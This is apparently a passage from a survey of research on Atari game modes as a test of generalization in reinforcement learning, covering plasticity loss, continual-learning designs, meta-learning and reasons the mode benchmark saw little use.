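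Some later research on pretraining has left modes out. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced the Atari Pre-training Benchmark in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They mention tests on modes and difficulties but consider the changes in such tests often minor, so they chose different games instead. They pretrained a large image network on 10 million steps of play from 50 games, 200,000 from each. They then fine-tuned it on three groups of games:

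- the same 50 games
- 10 other games of the same genres, such as shooting games, with new objects and rewards
- 5 games with unfamiliar mechanics, such as matching colours in Klax

The image-processing layers stayed frozen, and the rest of the network learned from either 50,000 frames of expert play or 50,000 steps of its own play. Pretraining on images or video, which teaches a network to recognise objects and follow their movement, helped in all three groups. Pretraining on demonstrations or rewards, which teaches it what to do in a particular game, helped on the games used in pretraining but helped less as the new games differed more from them.

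A new flavour usually keeps the objects and changes how they move or how mistakes are penalized, so it is closer to the first group than to the other two. Both kinds of pretraining might therefore help with modes, but the benchmark doesn't test this. "Minor" understates how much some modes affect an agent that gets no fine-tuning. In Freeway's m4d0, DQN agents lost half their score when the speed of some cars changed.

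### Rainbow on a repeating cycle of modes

An agent that learns tasks one after another faces two separate problems. It may forget earlier tasks, which is called catastrophic forgetting. It may also lose some of its ability to learn, which is called plasticity loss, and so do badly when relearning even a game it once learned easily.

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested for plasticity loss in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. In one experiment, the agent cycled repeatedly through modes of a single game, spending 20 million frames on each visit to a mode. The researchers never reset the network. They also kept the replay buffer between modes, but it was small compared with 20 million frames, so new play soon replaced play from the previous mode.

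The baseline for each later visit to a mode was the agent's score on its first visit. An agent that forgot everything but could still learn would match that score each time, so a lower score means the network has lost some of its ability to learn.

| Game | Modes in the cycle | Frames per cycle | Later visits compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 10 | 200 million | worse, especially in modes 4, 8, 20 and 36 |
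| Freeway | 8 | 160 million | faster relearning and higher scores |
| Space Invaders | 10 | 200 million | about as good, except in one mode |

Only Breakout showed clear plasticity loss, and it was worst in modes 4, 8, 20 and 36. The player can steer the ball in flight in modes 4, 20 and 36, and can catch and release it in mode 8. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the loss was worst in these modes because the extra control changes the game's dynamics most. (They write "30" for one of the steering modes, but Breakout has no mode 30, so they must mean 20.)

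This explanation is hard to reconcile with the scores of Rusu and colleagues, whose default-trained agents kept half to two thirds of the expert score when only steering or catching changed. By that measure, the modes are quite close to the default. An agent may transfer well to a mode and still lose the ability to improve at it, but if so, task similarity does not reliably predict plasticity loss. Abbas and colleagues themselves say such similarities are hard to judge beforehand.

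Losses were more widespread when the agent cycled through different games instead of modes. Both Rainbow and DQN got worse on repeat visits to most games. DQN also declined when each visit lasted 50 million frames, the same length as the 2018 training runs. Because some experiments took 50 days, the researchers averaged five runs and describe the results as demonstrations that such failures can happen.

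### Units that stop responding

To find out why the network stopped learning, Abbas and colleagues examined its weights, prediction error and gradients while it cycled through several games, including Alien. On the tenth visit to Alien, the weights changed only 20% as much as on the first. In an agent that played Alien without interruption, the figure was still 75%. The cycling agent's prediction error was large and growing, so it still had much to learn, but the gradients, which determine how each weight changes during training, had shrunk almost to zero.

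In the layers after the convolutions, fewer than 1% of the network's units still gave a nonzero output, which was probably the cause. Rainbow, like DQN, uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that outputs zero on every screen passes no gradient to its incoming weights, so training cannot correct them.

The researchers then replaced each ReLU with a concatenated ReLU, which has two outputs, one for the input and one for its negative:

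$$\text{CReLU}(x) = [\max(0, x),\ \max(0, -x)]$$

With an input of −3, a ReLU outputs 0 and a CReLU outputs 0 and 3. One of the CReLU's outputs is nonzero whenever its input is nonzero, so some gradient passes through. With CReLUs in place of ReLUs, Rainbow kept or improved its scores on repeat visits to all ten Breakout modes. A CReLU network with fewer weights than the original also kept its ability to learn when cycling through different games, so the gain did not come from extra weights.

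CReLUs did not prevent forgetting. Abbas and colleagues report that the agent had to relearn a game or mode each time it returned to it. In Freeway it learned faster than it had the first time, so the weights must have retained something useful even though the skill was gone.

Growing targets may also contribute to plasticity loss. As an agent improves, its correct Q-values rise, so the network has to fit larger numbers. Farebrother and colleagues simulated this in 2024 by training an image network on targets raised in five steps, with 5,000 updates per step. The network became slower at fitting new targets when trained with squared error, although the new targets were no harder to learn. With HL-Gauss, it fitted the later targets about as well as the early ones.

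### Adding a new module for each mode

A network cannot forget a policy whose weights no longer change. In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024) used this idea in a design called CompoNet. Their tasks include modes of Space Invaders. The agent trains one module on the first task and freezes it, then adds a new module for each later task. The new module receives the screen and the action probabilities that every earlier module would choose on that screen. Its output is

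$$\pi_k(s) = \text{norm}\Big(\sum_{j<k} w_j(s)\,\pi_j(s) + u_k(s)\Big)$$

where w_j(s) is the weight it gives to earlier policy j on this screen, u_k(s) is its own correction, and "norm" rescales the result into probabilities. Suppose two earlier policies would fire with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and the new module gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The combined proposal is to fire with probability 0.5, and the correction can raise or lower it.

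If an earlier policy already solves the new mode, a CompoNet module can give it all the weight. If a mixture of earlier policies would work, the module can learn that mixture. If none of them helps, the module's correction can override them, and the module learns from scratch. Rusu and colleagues chose source agents by their test scores, whereas CompoNet learns which ones to use while it plays.

In earlier designs of this kind, each new module connected to the hidden layers of all the previous ones, so the number of weights grew with the square of the number of tasks. In CompoNet, the number grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Malagón and colleagues report more transfer and higher scores than competing methods on robot-control and Atari tasks. However, the agent must be told when the task changes and must run every earlier module for each decision.

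*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) presents a method that expands the agent's internal model of the game instead of its set of policies. The researchers tested it on sequences of four tasks built from the modes and difficulties of five Atari games, including Crazy Climber. They found these tasks less straightforward for the method than their other tests, because the switches usually change how the game behaves without adding a new object that the agent could notice, as Freeway's trucks do.

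### Why regularization may have sped up fine-tuning in 2018

In 2018, Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN agents with dropout and L2 regularization, and these agents adapted faster to new flavours such as Freeway's m1d0. The regularized networks may have learned more general features, or they may have lost less plasticity and so stayed easier to train. If plasticity was the only reason, they would also have learned an unrelated game faster.

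L2 regularization could plausibly have this effect. A unit that outputs zero on every screen gets no gradient from the prediction error, but the penalty still pulls its weights towards zero. This keeps the unit's input closer to the activation threshold, so a smaller change in the layers below can make it active again.

The evidence that L2 regularization preserves plasticity is mixed. It helped in Juliani and Ash's grid mazes but did not improve C51 on Atari. Several other remedies that had worked elsewhere failed in their experiments, and some were worse than doing nothing. The methods that worked consistently, including in Procgen and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, were ones they call "regenerative", which keep moving the weights back towards the state of a fresh network. L2 regularization does this only roughly, because it pulls weights towards zero. The success of the regenerative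 methods fits Rusu and colleagues' view of why some networks transfer better.

Plasticity loss also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports severe losses in networks that learned thousands of image-classification tasks in a row. The 2018 agents changed tasks only once, after 50 million frames on the default flavour, which makes a large loss less likely. However, the data in reinforcement learning also shift within one game as the agent's play improves.

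Two results count more directly against plasticity loss as the main explanation. In Freeway, Abbas and colleagues' agent relearned modes faster on each return, without any L2 penalty. Rusu and colleagues' default experts, also trained without an L2 penalty, learned nearly all new flavours better than new agents did. Long training on one flavour apparently doesn't have to damage a network's ability to learn another. Both studies used stronger agents than DQN, so their results don't rule out a problem in plain DQN that Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN avoided.

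Two measurements on the 2018 networks could test whether the regularized network learns faster because it keeps more plasticity or because of what it learned about Freeway. A researcher could count the units that output zero on every screen at the end of training on the default flavour, with and without regularization, and could fine-tune both networks on an unrelated game, where skill at dodging traffic is useless. If the regularized network still learned faster there, plasticity would be the better explanation. If it learned faster only on other flavours of Freeway, its lead would more likely come from what it had learned about the game.

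## How much the mode benchmark has been used, and why not more

At least ten studies published between 2018 and 2026 trained or tested agents on the alternate modes of Atari games. Few of them used the modes as Farebrother and colleagues proposed, to test whether an agent trained on the default game can play a version it has never seen.

### Who has used the modes

Only two of the ten studies, Farebrother and colleagues (2018) and Rusu and colleagues (2022), centre on that test. Three others trained one network on many flavours or many games: *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022), Taiga and colleagues (2023), and Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024).

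The remaining five are continual-learning studies, in which an agent learns modes one after another. Three are from 2023 and 2024. Of the other two, *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses all eight modes of Freeway, and *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten modes of Space Invaders and seven of Freeway. So it is fair to say the modes have had little uptake as a test of generalization, but they have had more as a source of related tasks.

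Continual-learning researchers may be settling on a shared set of tasks. The 2026 study describes Freeway's modes in almost the same words as Malagón and colleagues, which suggests that its researchers reused the earlier list. Scores on these tasks still can't be compared with the 2018 scores. In Freeway, for example, Malagón and colleagues' agent chooses from three actions (wait, up and down), while the DQN agents chose from 18.

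Most of the studies rely on Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout, although 48 games have more than one flavour. Some of the studies also share an author with the paper that proposed the benchmark. Farebrother co-wrote Taiga and colleagues' study and the 2024 one, and Machado co-wrote the study by Abbas and colleagues.

### What most Atari papers report instead

Atari itself is still popular with researchers. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rank the ALE as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. They cite the 2018 study as evidence that trained agents are brittle. But their software, which rewrites more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, leaves out the mode and difficulty switches.

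A typical Atari paper reports how well an agent learned the default flavours. Training usually lasts 200 million frames on 57 or 60 games. Papers about learning from little data often use the Atari 100k benchmark instead, which allows 100,000 decisions, or just under two hours of play, on each of 26 games. Researchers then convert each score to a human-normalised score:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

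If random play earned 100 points and a human 1,100, an agent with 600 points would get a human-normalized score of 0.5. To summarize all the games in one number, many papers report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest.

None of this measures how an agent copes with a changed game. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kirk, Zhang and colleagues criticise work on Atari for testing an agent on the exact environment it was trained in. Even Farebrother kept to the usual format in later work. In *CALE* (2024), Farebrother and Castro added a continuous joystick to the ALE and mentioned the modes as one of the ALE's extensions, but they tested their agents on the standard 60 games for 200 million frames and the standard 26 games for 100,000 decisions.

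Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that the field favors papers that beat earlier scores over papers that explain how agents learn. He says many researchers consider the ALE "saturated" and have an incentive to move to benchmarks where gains are easier. His argument is about the ALE as a whole, but it also applies to modes. A researcher chasing high scores has little reason to test on them, and one who considers the ALE saturated is more likely to leave it than to try its other modes.

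### Competition from generated levels

Most games have four flavours or fewer, while an algorithm can generate as many levels as a researcher wants. Farebrother and colleagues acknowledged this disadvantage in 2018, though they did not predict that it would limit uptake. The small number of flavours is probably the strongest reason the benchmark has not been used more, because it matches what other researchers went on to do.

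Within a year, Cobbe and colleagues published CoinRun. They credited the Atari proposal with recognising that testing agents in their training environment had discouraged the use of regularization. Their main inspiration, however, was the Sonic benchmark of 2018, in which agents train on some levels of Sonic the Hedgehog games and then get 1 million steps to fine-tune on others. CoinRun replaced the fixed set of levels with a level generator. In Procgen, which followed in 2020, agents train on 200 levels and are tested on the full range. The Atari modes are one of 55 environments for testing generalization that Kirk and colleagues list, and 21 of the 55 (38%) use generated content.

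With thousands of levels, one odd test level hardly affects the average score, and researchers can plot how that score changes as they add training levels. H.E.R.O. has only four flavours besides the default, so one odd flavour can distort the result.

But generated levels do not replace modes. In an environment like Procgen, a single random number, the seed, decides everything about a level. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers can choose only how many levels to train on, so they cannot change one feature and measure its effect. Modes make this possible. Mode 1 of Space Invaders, for example, differs from the default only in its moving shields. Modes also change how objects move. Only 19 of the 55 environments do this, because such changes are harder to program than new layouts or colours. Kirk and colleagues recommend that future environments combine generated content with features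 that researchers can set directly.

### No agreed test

Kirk and colleagues define a benchmark as an environment plus an evaluation protocol, which fixes the versions an agent trains on, the versions it is tested on, and how much training it gets. By that definition, the ALE supplies the environment for a mode benchmark but not the protocol. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists each game's legal mode numbers and default mode, but it includes no recommended split into training and test flavours, no frame budget and no reference scores. Its table of flavours doesn't explain what each mode changes, so researchers have to look that up in the game manuals, as Rusu and colleagues did.

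Farebrother and colleagues proposed a protocol, but it did not become a standard. Rusu and colleagues trained for four times as long and averaged the best three of 64 agents, whereas the protocol averages all five of its agents. Taiga and colleagues trained on many flavours at once. New researchers therefore have no agreed list of scores to beat.

The alternate modes also lack human scores. Researchers usually scale Atari results using the average scores of one expert player, whom Mnih and colleagues tested on the default games. Without a human score for Freeway's m1d0, they cannot put a result there on the same scale. *HackAtari* gives a fuller set of reference scores for each altered game, covering random play, human players, agents trained on the original game and agents trained on the altered version.

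It is reasonable to infer that these gaps put researchers off, because a standard test makes it easy to compare a new method with older ones. Filling the gaps would take little work, at least for a few games, because one tester was enough for the default flavours. Ordinary Atari research is not strict about its protocol either. Researchers choose quite different subsets of games, and Castro found that the choice can dramatically change the ranking of DQN and Rainbow.

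### Harder variants and the cost of baselines

Most modes are harder than the default, which makes a drop in score ambiguous. Kirk and colleagues note that, in general, a gap between training and test scores is hard to interpret when the test may be harder or easier than the training data. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in JAXtari, where some modifications make comparisons ambiguous because they change a game's goal, difficulty or best strategy.

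This reason has direct support. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduced its own simplified variants of Atari games so that difficulty could not explain a drop in score.

Researchers who use the original modes must instead train new agents from scratch on every flavour they test. In Farebrother and Castro's experiments, one run of 200 million frames took five to seven days on one graphics processor. At that speed, five runs on each of the 60 default games take four to six years of processor time. The 366 other flavours in Machado and colleagues' list add 1,830 runs, or another 25 to 35 years. Tuning the agent separately for each flavour, as Rusu and colleagues did, multiplies the processor time again.

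Nobody cites this computing time as the reason for avoiding modes, and it explains only part of the neglect. A study of a few flavours is feasible. The nine new flavours of 2018 needed 45 baseline runs of 50 million frames each. Baselines can also be reused, and Rusu and colleagues published scores for 72 flavours, though some of the scores look like substitutes for missing measurements. Faster software could remove most of the computing time. With JAXtari, an agent can finish 100 million steps in under an hour on one processor, but it has no modes to train on.

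### What the software loads

A program that asks the ALE for Freeway gets the default flavour unless it requests another. This may have limited use of the modes, but that is an inference, based on a comparison with sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues introduced to the ALE in the same 2017 paper as the modes. Sticky actions are now on by default, while the mode is still an optional setting. Farebrother and Castro, who cite Machado and colleagues' protocol, used sticky actions but no alternate modes.

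Castro gives another example of how software settings shape research. Some popular libraries end an episode when the agent loses a life, while others continue until the game is over. This setting can change scores a great deal, yet it depends on which library a researcher happens to use.

Other researchers report results on whichever mode is the default, so a researcher who changes the mode loses the comparison with earlier papers. Effort can't be the obstacle, because selecting a mode takes one extra argument in the code.

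Sticky actions are an imperfect comparison because they fix a flaw in the standard test without adding any work, while modes add new tests to run.

### Modes that test memory

Some modes hide objects, so an agent with a memory as short as DQN's can score badly there even if it generalizes well. There is little sign that this has discouraged researchers who want a clean test of generalization. Invisible objects appear in 22 of the 72 flavours that Rusu and colleagues covered: 16 in Space Invaders, 6 in Breakout and none in Freeway. Researchers can easily leave those out, but the ten Space Invaders tasks in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* include modes 8 and 9, both of which have invisible aliens.

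### Early failures, including meta-learning

The 2018 results were discouraging. Zero-shot scores were poor, and Farebrother and colleagues got no positive results from the two meta-learning methods they tried, MAML and Reptile.

The methods search for easily adapted starting weights in different ways. MAML tries a small training step on each practice task i and adjusts the starting weights θ so that the loss after that step is as low as possible:

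$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

Here L_i is the loss on task i and α is the size of the trial step. Reptile is simpler. It trains on one task for several steps, reaches new weights θ_i, and moves the starting weights a fraction ε of the way towards them:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \varepsilon(\theta_i - \theta)$$

Suppose one weight starts at 1.0 and training on Freeway's m1d0 takes it to 3.0. With ε = 0.1, the new starting value is 1.2. Training on another flavour then moves it in a different direction. Over many tasks, the starting weights should settle at values from which the agent can learn any of the tasks with little further training.

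This probably failed on Atari flavours for two reasons, though both are inferences. Meta-learning needs many practice tasks, and most games have only a handful of flavours. It also works best when a few updates produce visible progress, but the DQN agents needed up to 2.5 million updates to learn one flavour. In Freeway, an agent gets no reward until it crosses the road, so its first updates provide almost no information about which starting weights are better.

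DQN's failure to transfer may have discouraged work on meta-learning, which Bellemare suggested in 2017 as one use for the flavours, but it is a weak explanation for the benchmark's low use overall. Poor early scores often attract researchers to a benchmark because they leave room for improvement. Later results were also more encouraging. Rusu and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked on nearly every flavour, and Taiga and colleagues got better transfer by pretraining on more flavours.

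### Publication as a workshop paper

Farebrother and colleagues presented their study at a NeurIPS workshop and released it as a preprint, which gave it less visibility than a main conference paper, but this is probably the weakest explanation for the benchmark's limited use. Cobbe, Kirk, Castro and Delfosse, alone or with colleagues, all cite the study, so researchers in the field knew about it. The modes first appeared in a journal paper by Machado and colleagues. A method can also spread from a workshop paper or preprint, as PPO did. Delfosse and colleagues use PPO as their standard baseline, and it has been available only as a preprint since 2017.

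### The case for keeping the modes

Defenders of the modes still make the 2018 argument that variants made for people are free of experimenter bias. Castro extends it to the whole ALE. He says the difficulty modes are useful for studying generalization and curriculum learning, in which an agent practises on easier tasks before harder ones.

Delfosse and colleagues also praise Atari games as free of experimenter bias, but they designed the JAXtari variants themselves. They reduce the risk of bias by labelling each modification with the kind of change it makes and its expected effect, but they are still choosing the changes while wanting to expose an agent's weaknesses.

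Practical obstacles remain even though the flavours are unbiased. Nobody can interpret a low score on a flavour without a baseline, and most flavours have none.

### Tests on unseen games in late 2026

Newer tests of adaptation use games that are unfamiliar from the start. In ARC-AGI-3, a general-purpose model gets no instructions and must discover how each game works and what its goal is (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*). When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026), humans could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb", with 100% for Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.
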